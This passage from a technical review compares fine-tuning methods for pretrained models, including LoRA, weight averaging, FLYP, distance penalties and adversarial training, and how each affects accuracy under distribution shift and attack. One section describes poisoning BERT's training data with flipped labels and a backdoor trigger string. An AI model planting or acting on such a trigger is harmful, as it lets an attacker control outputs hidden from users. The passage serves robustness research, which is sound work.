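| LoRA at its best rate, 0.00005 | 91.9% | 51.9% |

When each method uses its best learning rate for the new task, LoRA scores higher on both that task and general ability. Averaged across all four rates, LoRA keeps more of the model's general ability but is 18 points less accurate on the new task. Almost all of that gap comes from the lowest rate, 0.000001, at which LoRA had barely begun to learn the task and scored 19.1%. At the other three rates it averaged about 88%. A researcher who compared the methods only at the lowest rate could wrongly conclude that LoRA can't learn the task.

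The learning rate also matters when the method stays the same. In a sweep of full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, raising the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 lowered accuracy on satellite images slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%. But accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 12.7% to 2.1%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. A developer who measured only accuracy on satellite images would see almost no difference between the two models.

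Xia recommends comparing methods at matched learning rates, but a shared rate can favour one method. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines swept learning rates for 14 language models and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, a ratio it could not adequately explain. At a shared rate, LoRA is therefore likely to be training too slowly, full fine-tuning too fast, or both. Thinking Machines warns in its *LoRA Primer* that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA.

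A shared batch size can have a similar effect. Thinking Machines found that, on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's error rose more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size increased. Raising LoRA's rank did not eliminate the difference.

On Pets, Xia's finding that LoRA preserves more general ability still holds when each method uses its own best learning rate. But LoRA's best rate was also the highest that Xia tried, so a higher rate might improve its accuracy on the new task and damage more of its general ability.

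Research on improved versions of LoRA has the same weakness. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 earlier studies and found that 46 used one fixed learning rate. When they tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants separately, the best scores of all ten were within 1 to 2% of each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how a poorly chosen rate can make one method falsely appear better than another. At a rate of 0.000001, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it can learn at a rate that is too low for ordinary LoRA.

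These results weaken Li and colleagues' ranking of methods. They tuned the learning rate for each method, which is fairer than using one rate for all, but the resulting rates differed widely. On CIFAR-10, BitFit's rate was 0.00001, fifty times lower than LoRA's 0.0005. BitFit's larger area under the Pareto frontier could come from training only the biases, from the low learning rate, or from both.

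BitFit's listed rate may also be a mistake. Li and colleagues say they chose a base rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and adjusted it by a factor for each method, which was 10 for BitFit and linear probing. For the other methods, the listed rates equal the base rate multiplied by the factor. For BitFit and linear probing, the rates listed in the attack experiments are possible only if the base rate was divided by 10, while those in the distribution-shift experiments, 0.0005 to 0.001, are consistent with multiplying. If the low rates are not a misprint, Li and colleagues trained both methods at a hundredth of the intended rate in the attack experiments. That could help explain BitFit's high ranking and linear probing's low one.

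### LoRA rank and poisoned training data

A higher LoRA rank lets training change a weight matrix in more independent directions, so rank could plausibly affect robustness. The most detailed evidence concerns attacks on the training data. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, fine-tuned BERT-large on six language tasks with ranks from 4 to 512. They tested two attacks:

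- **Label flipping:** the attacker gives randomly chosen training examples the wrong label.
- **A backdoor:** the attacker adds a short string of symbols to some training examples and labels them all 1, so that the model learns to answer 1 whenever the string appears.

Low ranks did worse with flipped labels, and accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell significantly when the rank was below 16. Against the backdoor, high ranks did worse. Liang and colleagues argue that a low rank leaves less room to learn a separate rule for the trigger, but also produces an oversimplified model that wrong labels can distort more easily.

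Their experiments don't fully isolate the effect of rank, because the low-rank runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the high-rank runs. A higher rate might by itself make a model fit more of the wrong labels. Using the same rate for every rank wouldn't always solve this problem, because *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best rate stays roughly constant across ranks in some configurations but falls as rank rises in others.

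Liang and colleagues define robustness to poisoned training data as how little a model's parameter updates change when someone tampers with its training examples. This is different from robustness to perturbed test inputs. A model could resist flipped labels during training and still change its diagnosis when a doctor writes "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction". *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) also varied rank, in a system where many devices train a shared model and some attack it by sending harmful updates. Accuracy rose by 2.42% between ranks 4 and 8 and by another 0.35% at rank 16, then fell at higher ranks.

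There is little evidence on how rank affects accuracy on perturbed test inputs. Xia tried ranks 4, 8 and 16 on EuroSAT, but measured accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy was 40.5%, 47.3% and 39.4%, respectively, with no steady trend.

### Sweeps on specialised data

Very few sweeps of these settings use data from a specialised field, and these few do not measure accuracy on perturbed inputs. Xia's satellite images are the closest to specialised data among the image experiments. Lee and colleagues included programming tasks but measured only ordinary accuracy.

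*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical data, trying three learning rates, three batch sizes and up to six passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised medical accuracy from 35.3% to 44.8% but lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 91.8% to 36.4%, a large loss of general ability even with tuned settings. These results don't show whether a different learning rate would have made the model's medical answers more stable when the wording of a question changed.

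## Experiments on accuracy under distribution shift

Some pretrained models can do a task without fine-tuning. CLIP, for example, can classify images by matching them to captions. A model's accuracy without training on the task is called zero-shot accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under distribution shift rose during fine-tuning and then levelled off. But when a model starts with good zero-shot accuracy, fine-tuning can leave its accuracy under distribution shift lower than before.

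### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues explain this loss with a two-layer linear network. The lower layer is a matrix B that turns an input x into features, and the head v combines the features into a prediction:

f(x) = v · Bx

For a training example with correct output y, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the lower layer by

ΔB = −2η (f(x) − y) v xᵀ

With a random head, the error f(x) − y is usually large at first, so B changes a lot, but only along the directions of the training inputs. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Bu stay the same. The head ends up fitted to the changed features and works badly with the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

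Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is their sum. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by the head, v. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the head is randomly initialized at v = 2. x₂ is 0 in all the training inputs.

For the training input (1, 0), the network outputs 2 instead of 1. The gradient of the squared error is 4 for b₁, 2 for v and 0 for b₂, so the pretrained b₁ changes faster than the faulty head v. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its initial value of −3, and training stops when b₁v = 1.

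| Model | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After full fine-tuning | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but only linear probing gives the correct output of 1 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1). Stopping fine-tuning early wouldn't help, because v only moves from 2 to 1.82 and never gets near 1. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random, full fine-tuning has some error under shift throughout training, while linear probing ends with none. The proof requires the shifted data to include directions missing from the training data.

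The example also suggests a remedy, the two-stage LP-FT method introduced earlier. If linear probing first sets v to 1, the training error is already zero, so full fine-tuning changes nothing.

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on six training sets and ten shifted test sets.

| Method | Average accuracy in distribution | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
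| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than linear probing in distribution but 7 points less accurate under shift. A good part of the gap under shift comes from DomainNet, where models trained on sketches scored 55.5% on other styles with full fine-tuning and 79.7% with linear probing. Without DomainNet, the average gap under shift is 5 points. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets that closely resemble the training data.

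Li and colleagues found the opposite ranking on DomainNet, where full fine-tuning did best under shift and linear probing did worst. The two groups used different pretrained networks, which may explain the conflict. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could outperform linear probing under shift when they started from a network with weaker features.

Measurements on real networks only partly match the linear model. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The familiar features moved more, as the model predicts, but the unfamiliar ones were far from fixed. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001.

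The linear probing step in LP-FT takes little compute, and the method suits any pretrained network that needs a new head. But a random head can't fully explain the loss of robustness. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a head built from its own captions, and average accuracy on five shifted test sets still fell from 58.7% to 54.8%.

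### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a method called WiSE-FT that changes the model only after training has finished. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing weight α ranges from 0 (the pretrained model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five test sets with distribution shift: a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified.

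| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (α = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

The averaged model beats both of the others on both measures.

Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because it is then the same as averaging their scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the pretrained model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ordinary ones. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the pretrained model scores "lemon" 4 points above "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 point above "lemon". The average puts "lemon" 1.5 points ahead, which is the more confident model's answer.

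This argument doesn't apply to averaging every layer, because a deep network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a model no better than chance. Averaging a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version works because accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues don't explain why it stays high.

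WiSE-FT needs no extra training and doesn't slow the finished model. It also makes the choice of learning rate less risky. Wortsman and colleagues found that learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. Averaging the weights removed the tradeoff between the two accuracies even at the higher rate.

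"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) when no better value is known. Goyal and colleagues instead chose the α with the highest accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, so they needed no shifted data. For a smaller CLIP model with plain fine-tuning, averaging with this α raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 82.5% and accuracy under shift from 54.8% to 61.3%.

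The main restriction is that the pretrained model must already be able to do the task. For networks without a usable head, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear probe with the LP-FT model instead. For fields with only a few labelled images per class, *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) trains several small adapters on top of a frozen network and averages their outputs. Placing the adapters' hidden layers side by side turns them into a single wider adapter with exactly the same output. Roschkowski reports that the combination is more accurate and more robust to shift than any single adapter in it.

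Averaging can help language models too, although the best-known results concern a different goal. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a model fine-tuned on reasoning problems, to keep the variety of the early version's answers and the accuracy of the later one.

### Keeping the pretraining loss

In pretraining, CLIP learns to match each image in a batch with its own caption and to separate it from the other captions. Standard fine-tuning drops the captions and replaces the pretraining loss with one that trains a classifier on the image features. Goyal and colleagues propose FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", which turns each class label into a caption and keeps the pretraining loss.

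FLYP scored 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.2% under distribution shift, compared with 81.4% and 54.8% for standard fine-tuning. LP-FT matched FLYP under shift (60.5%) but scored lower on ImageNet (81.8%). When Goyal and colleagues also averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the pretrained model, FLYP had the highest accuracy on both, at 82.9% and 63.2%.

It isn't clear why FLYP works. It trains the text encoder as well as the image encoder, but training both with the standard classification loss gave worse results. When a batch contains several images of the same class, FLYP's contrastive loss also pushes each image away from captions that describe it correctly. Removing this apparent flaw lowered accuracy on tissue slides by 1.3%. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) reports better results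 from treating all same-class pairs as correct matches, but its method also changes the loss and the captions.

FLYP applies only to models with a text encoder, and the classes need names that the encoder can represent meaningfully. A hospital would first need to translate its internal diagnosis codes into words.

### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Another approach is to hold the model back during training. The simplest version, L2-SP, adds a penalty to the training error:

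(λ/2) × (distance between the current and pretrained weights)²

Tests of this penalty on CLIP have produced conflicting results, as have tests of LP-FT. The table compares the results of Goyal and colleagues with those in *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024).

| Study | Change in accuracy under shift with L2-SP | Change with LP-FT |
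|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | +3.1 points | +5.7 points |
| Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | +0.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Tian and colleagues | −0.9 points | −0.4 points |

All changes are relative to plain fine-tuning on ImageNet in the same study. The training settings and exact sets of shifted images differ, so neither method's benefit seems reliable.

Tian and colleagues argue that L2-SP fails because it restrains every layer all the time. Their alternative, selective projection decay, checks each layer at every training step. It acts only if the gradient indicates that moving the layer further from its pretrained weights would increase the error. If θ̃ is the layer after an ordinary step, the method then sets

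θ = θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), where r = (increase in distance from θ₀) / (new distance)

and r is 0 if the distance didn't increase. Suppose a step takes a layer from a distance of 1.0 to 1.1, so r = 0.1/1.1. With λ = 1, the layer returns to a distance of 1.0. With λ = 2, it moves back to 0.9.

One experiment compared the two penalties, L2-SP and selective decay, on a CLIP model fine-tuned on DomainNet's clip art. Without a penalty, the model scored 79.9% on clip art and 41.3% on other styles. No strength of L2-SP raised accuracy on other styles above 41.8%, while selective decay raised it to 45.7% and also raised accuracy on clip art to 81.2%.

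Tian and colleagues attribute the gain to staying closer to the pretrained model, but which layers change also appears to matter. In their results, the L2-SP model scored 41.1% on other styles and the selectively trained model scored 45.3%, although both had the same total distance of 0.34.

Selective decay doesn't require zero-shot ability, but it does require a copy of the pretrained weights in memory. LoRA removes this requirement because the added matrices can be pulled towards zero instead. Tian and colleagues used this version on a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 87.4% on the original questions and from 78.9% to 79.5% on a test set of reworded ones, so the gap between the two grew slightly.

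### Current results on ImageNet

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) restrict which features a model may use. ViT-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP, represents each image as 512 numbers. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites those numbers as a mixture of 16 features chosen from 2,048. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint".

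During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalises the model for using features that the pretrained model didn't use for the same image, and for changes that the autoencoder's features can't express. The model can still strengthen or weaken features already in use. In one example, the pretrained model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, another kind of sailing ship. SAE-FT corrected the answer by strengthening the "pirate ship" feature and weakening the "schooner" feature without removing it.

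The table gives results for two CLIP models and for SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind. Accuracy under shift is the average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Method | ViT-B/16: ImageNet | ViT-B/16: shift | ViT-L/14: ImageNet | ViT-L/14: shift | SigLIP2: ImageNet | SigLIP2: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 84.7% | 65.2% | 82.8% | 60.5% |
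| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 86.1% | 75.8% | 84.8% | 72.8% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 85.3% | 73.0% |

Plain fine-tuning hardly changed ViT-B/16's average accuracy under shift, but its accuracy rose by 9.8 points on the re-creation of the ImageNet test set and fell by 6.4 points on artistic renditions. The same fine-tuning lowered SigLIP2's average by more than 11 points. WiSE-FT recovered that loss, although SigLIP2's accuracy on renditions, 89.5%, was still below the pretrained model's 91.7%.

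SAE-FT's advantage over simpler methods is small, as Morelli and colleagues acknowledge. With a plain penalty on changes to the 512 numbers, ViT-B/16 scored 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% under shift. They say the main benefit of SAE-FT is being able to see which features change. It adds about 5% to training time over ten passes through ImageNet, mostly for preparing the autoencoder.

Preserving more of the pretrained features also did little for accuracy under distribution shift beyond a certain point. The overlap with the pretrained model's features was 19% after plain fine-tuning, 43% with WiSE-FT, 67% with the simple penalty and 78% with SAE-FT, but the last three methods were within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy.

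TRACER, the method of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, did better on the same four shifted test sets (65.5%) and had almost the same ImageNet accuracy as SAE-FT (82.8%). It trains the model to agree with a weighted average of its own earlier versions, including the pretrained one. Each pass through the data takes about 22 minutes instead of 16.

### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

Morelli and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on two specialised datasets. iWildCam contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, and its shifted test set comes from different cameras. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and weights rare and common species equally. FMoW contains satellite images, and its shifted score is accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate.

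| Method | iWildCam: familiar cameras | iWildCam: new cameras | FMoW: in distribution | FMoW: worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6% | 40.2% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2% | 42.1% |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2% | 42.8% |

Plain fine-tuning greatly improved both scores on both datasets. CLIP could barely do these tasks beforehand, so it had little accuracy under shift to lose. A domain model in a field that pretraining hardly covered may also have little to lose.

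On iWildCam, WiSE-FT with the best α scores lower than plain fine-tuning on both measures, but the comparison is unreliable. At α = 1, WiSE-FT is the fine-tuned model, so the best α shouldn't do worse on both. The two rows probably use different fine-tuned models, since Morelli and colleagues took the plain fine-tuning results from another paper.

Goyal and colleagues made the comparison with a single fine-tuned model. On iWildCam, averaging after plain fine-tuning left the scores unchanged at 48.1 and 35.0. Wortsman and colleagues, who used a larger CLIP model, found that α = 0.5 raised the score on new cameras by 6.2 points. Averaging probably helps only if the pretrained model has already learned something useful about the task. Tian and colleagues found that averaging lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 71.4% for the visual question-answering model, which scored 54.4% before fine-tuning.

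SAE-FT's 2.5-point lead over plain fine-tuning on new cameras is also uncertain, because SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 across runs.

### Whether a tradeoff remains after averaging

The results of Wortsman and colleagues for the large CLIP model still show a small tradeoff. The highest ImageNet accuracy at any α was 87.1%, and the highest average accuracy under shift was 77.4%. If a single α achieved both, their mean would be about 82.2%. The best mean at any α was 81.9%, so the two peaks must be at different settings. At α = 0.5, the model is only 0.3 and 0.5 points below them. These losses are small compared with that of plain fine-tuning, which is 8 points less accurate under shift than the same mixture.

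Better training can also raise the whole robustness-accuracy curve. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) added a penalty that favours simpler functions during fine-tuning, then averaged the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. The resulting curve was above that of standard fine-tuning at every mixing weight.

The best current methods still differ in whether they favour ImageNet accuracy or accuracy under shift. In the comparison by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, a weight-averaging method called Model Stock had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 84.1%, but its accuracy under shift was 62.4%. TRACER had 82.8% on ImageNet and 65.5% under shift. Changing the strength of a penalty can also shift this balance slightly. When Morelli and colleagues raised SAE-FT's penalty from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5% and accuracy under shift rose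 from 64.3% to 64.7%.

Fine-tuning the large CLIP model raised its accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 4.8 under distribution shift. The averaged model has the same architecture and is better on both measures, so the plain fine-tuned model isn't on the Pareto frontier. No mathematical limit on what a classifier can achieve could have made its loss of robustness necessary for its gain in accuracy. Fine-tuning had moved the weights too far even for ordinary ImageNet photographs, since moving them halfway back improved accuracy there too.

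This conclusion depends on the starting model and the training recipe. When Tian and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to their own ImageNet model, accuracy under shift rose from 47.0% to 55.6%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.9%. Selective decay improved on plain fine-tuning on both measures, with 84.2% on ImageNet and 50.1% under shift, so the plain model was still not on the frontier. WiSE-FT was 5.5 points more accurate than selective decay under shift but 3.3 points less accurate on ImageNet. Neither method would protect the model from a deliberate attack, which reduces the accuracy of such models to nearly zero.

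## Experiments that train on adversarial examples

The usual defence against deliberate attacks is adversarial training. It looks for the weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where (x, y) is a training image with its label, f is the network with weights θ, and no entry of δ may be larger than ε. The inner maximum is the worst error an attacker can cause within the budget. The outer minimum makes that worst error as small as possible.

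In practice, developers approximate the inner maximum with PGD. One training step has three parts:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image in the batch to find a δ that raises its error.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and calculate how the error on them depends on each weight.
3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this error, then discard the altered images.

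Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.2) has the label +1 and a score of 0.8. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 lowers x₁ and raises x₂, giving (0.4, 0.3) and a score of 0.5. Under the common loss function ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47. One training step on the altered input, at a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from 2 and −1 to 2.15 and −0.89. This raises the lowest score the attacker can reach from 0.5 to 0.59.

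Each PGD step requires another pass through the network, so training with the ten steps used in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* takes about ten times as much compute. For language models, typos and rewordings can replace pixel changes.

### The training budget as a dial

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy because, as in the Tsipras model, it stops a classifier from using features that help on clean inputs but are weak enough for an attacker to reverse.

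Raising the training budget ε makes the model use fewer features. For example, if three features have strengths of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3, all three are useful at a budget of 0.01, but only the strongest is useful at 0.1. Deep networks are more complicated, but their clean accuracy also tends to fall as the training budget rises.

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) trained CLIP on TinyImageNet using TeCoA, a common method that trains the model to match attacked images with captions naming their classes. They averaged accuracy over TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. Pretrained CLIP had 59.9% clean accuracy.

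| Budget in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| 4/255 | 36.9% | 7.9% |
| 8/255 | 30.1% | 1.4% |

The test attack gets stronger from row to row along with the training budget, so the last column doesn't show that a larger budget makes a model less robust.

### What mattered in 1,440 training configurations

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) compared ways of fine-tuning with attacks at a fixed budget of 4/255. It combined 40 pretrained networks, two losses, three update protocols and six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The datasets cover general objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images. It tested each configuration in five ways: on clean images, on common corruptions, and against attacks under three definitions of the size of a change, for a total of 7,200 robustness measurements.

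The study adds up each model's accuracy over the five tests and six datasets. Dividing the total by 30 gives an average accuracy. The update protocol made the largest difference to the best result:

| Update protocol | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 66% |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 30% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 26% |

The best score is 2.6 times the score with five epochs and 2.2 times the score with linear probing. The paper's text describes it as 61% and 53% higher, but those percentages are roughly how far the other two scores fall below it.

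The choice of network also mattered a lot. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the averages ranged from 9% to 66%. The ten top-ranked configurations across the tests all used large networks and the TRADES loss. Six used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The top configuration used ConvNeXt-Base, pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-22k. The table compares this network with ViT-Base, a vision Transformer of similar size.

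| Pretraining | ConvNeXt, TRADES | ConvNeXt, classic adversarial training | ViT, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet-22k | 66.0% | 53.3% | 30.7% |
| Captions, as in CLIP | 64.7% | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| Labels, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 56.7% | 50.4% | 25.9% |
| Labels with adversarial training, ImageNet-1k | 55.4% | 45.9% | 30.9% |
| Labels, ImageNet-1k | 54.7% | 48.0% | 41.7% |

ConvNeXt beat ViT by a wide margin regardless of pretraining. Pretraining with labels instead of captions gave ConvNeXt a much smaller advantage of 1.3 points, and ViT did better with captions. So the success of "convolutional networks pretrained with labels" seems to come more from the network than from the labels.

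The study suggests that convolutional networks did so well because they tend to overfit local patterns and TRADES corrects this better than classic adversarial training, but no experiment tests this idea. The small training sets, of 1,020 to 6,922 images, may also have favoured convolutional networks, which are built to combine neighbouring pixels, whereas a standard vision Transformer has to learn to do so. The results for Swin, a Transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, fit this explanation. After supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k, Swin averaged 60.2%, more than ConvNeXt with the same pretraining.

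Adversarial pretraining helped most when fine-tuning was brief or limited to the final layer (linear probing). Adversarially pretrained networks took the top four places after five epochs and the top three with linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth. Developers with little computing power therefore have more reason to look for a robust pretrained network than those who can train for longer.

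### Starting at full strength

Many of the low scores may reflect a failure to learn the task at all. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained networks on five datasets and found that training on adversarial examples from the first step delayed learning. Without attacks, validation accuracy rose in the first epoch. With an attack budget of 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft, which has 100 similar types of aeroplane. Training ended at epoch 50, which left little time to learn the task.

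Their explanation is that strong attacks distort the features the network needs for the new task. A pretrained network without adversarial training has no defence against these attacks, so its features for an attacked image may contain little information about what the image shows. Lowering the clean error and lowering the adversarial error can then require opposite changes to the weights. In one of their runs, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the clean error while the adversarial error grew.

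Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the network learn the task before the attacks begin. For a target budget ε, the budget at epoch t is

- 0 before epoch 12
- ε × (t − 12)/25 from epoch 12 to epoch 37
- ε from epoch 37 to the end

With a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 22 is 1.6/255. The table gives averages over the six networks for that target.

| Dataset | Fixed budget: clean | Fixed budget: robust | Schedule: clean | Schedule: robust |
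|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% | 3.5% | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 25.7% | 14.2% | 82.4% | 45.3% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 47.2% | 23.6% | 77.4% | 34.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.0% | 18.8% | 70.8% | 21.5% |
| Caltech-256 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| *Average* | 38.2% | 20.6% | 76.2% | 36.0% |

At 8/255, the schedule raised average clean accuracy from 19.4% to 69.3% and average robust accuracy from 8.2% to 21.7%. Clean accuracy improved in every pairing of network and dataset at both budgets, but robust accuracy was lower with the schedule in 9 of the 30 pairings at 4/255 and in 3 at 8/255. The schedule's benefit may be larger than this comparison suggests, because Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule.

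The schedule also halves the average budget over the run, which could by itself make learning easier, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing a random budget between 0 and ε for each epoch, which averages about half of ε too. On Aircraft, Swin reached 30.1% clean accuracy with random budgets and 73.8% with the schedule. Strong attacks early in training therefore seem to cause much of the loss in clean accuracy.

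A sudden change can be just as harmful. The next table shows the results for Swin on Stanford Cars, with a target of 4/255 and different timings.

| Budget starts to rise | Budget reaches 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | At once | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
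| Epoch 12 | Epoch 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Among the gradual schedules, reaching the full budget earlier also raises robust accuracy, but each added point comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Reaching it at epoch 37 instead of epoch 50 adds 7.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Reaching it at epoch 30 adds another 4.1 points and loses another 1.7. Starting at epoch 5 and finishing at epoch 25 adds only 1.3 more and loses another 1.9. The fixed budget in the first row has lower clean and robust accuracy than all four gradual schedules, so its low clean accuracy isn't the result of trading accuracy for robustness.

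These results also cast doubt on rankings of networks trained with a fixed perturbation budget, including those in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. At 4/255, the ConvNeXt pretrained with CLIP averaged 24.1% clean accuracy with a fixed budget, compared with 61.1% for the ConvNeXt pretrained with labels. With the schedule, the two had 80.7% and 84.1% clean accuracy, and the CLIP version had higher robust accuracy, at 49.1% compared with 45.7%.

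A schedule is less necessary for a network that has already been adversarially pretrained. On Stanford Cars at 4/255, a robust ConvNeXt reached 86.1% clean and 68.4% robust accuracy with a fixed budget. The schedule raised clean accuracy to 88.4% but lowered robust accuracy to 63.9%.

### Loss geometry and CLIP

In CLIP, robustness to distribution shift is a poor guide to robustness to attack. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and attacked it with a budget of 4/255. The pretrained model and models fine-tuned with five methods that don't train on attacks, including WiSE-FT and FLYP, had at most 0.01% accuracy on every attacked test set. Without attacks, their accuracy ranged from 60.9% to 68.8% on artistic renditions and from 22.5% to 32.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong.

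Chopra and colleagues argue that a model needs three properties to do well on clean, shifted and attacked images together. It should stay close to the pretrained weights, its error should change little when the weights change, and its features should be stable when the image changes. Their method, GRACE, has a component for each:

- LoRA is there to keep the model close to its pretrained weights.
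- A second attack alters the weights as well as the image, and training lowers the error at the altered weights. Layers where the error curves more sharply get a higher-rank alteration.
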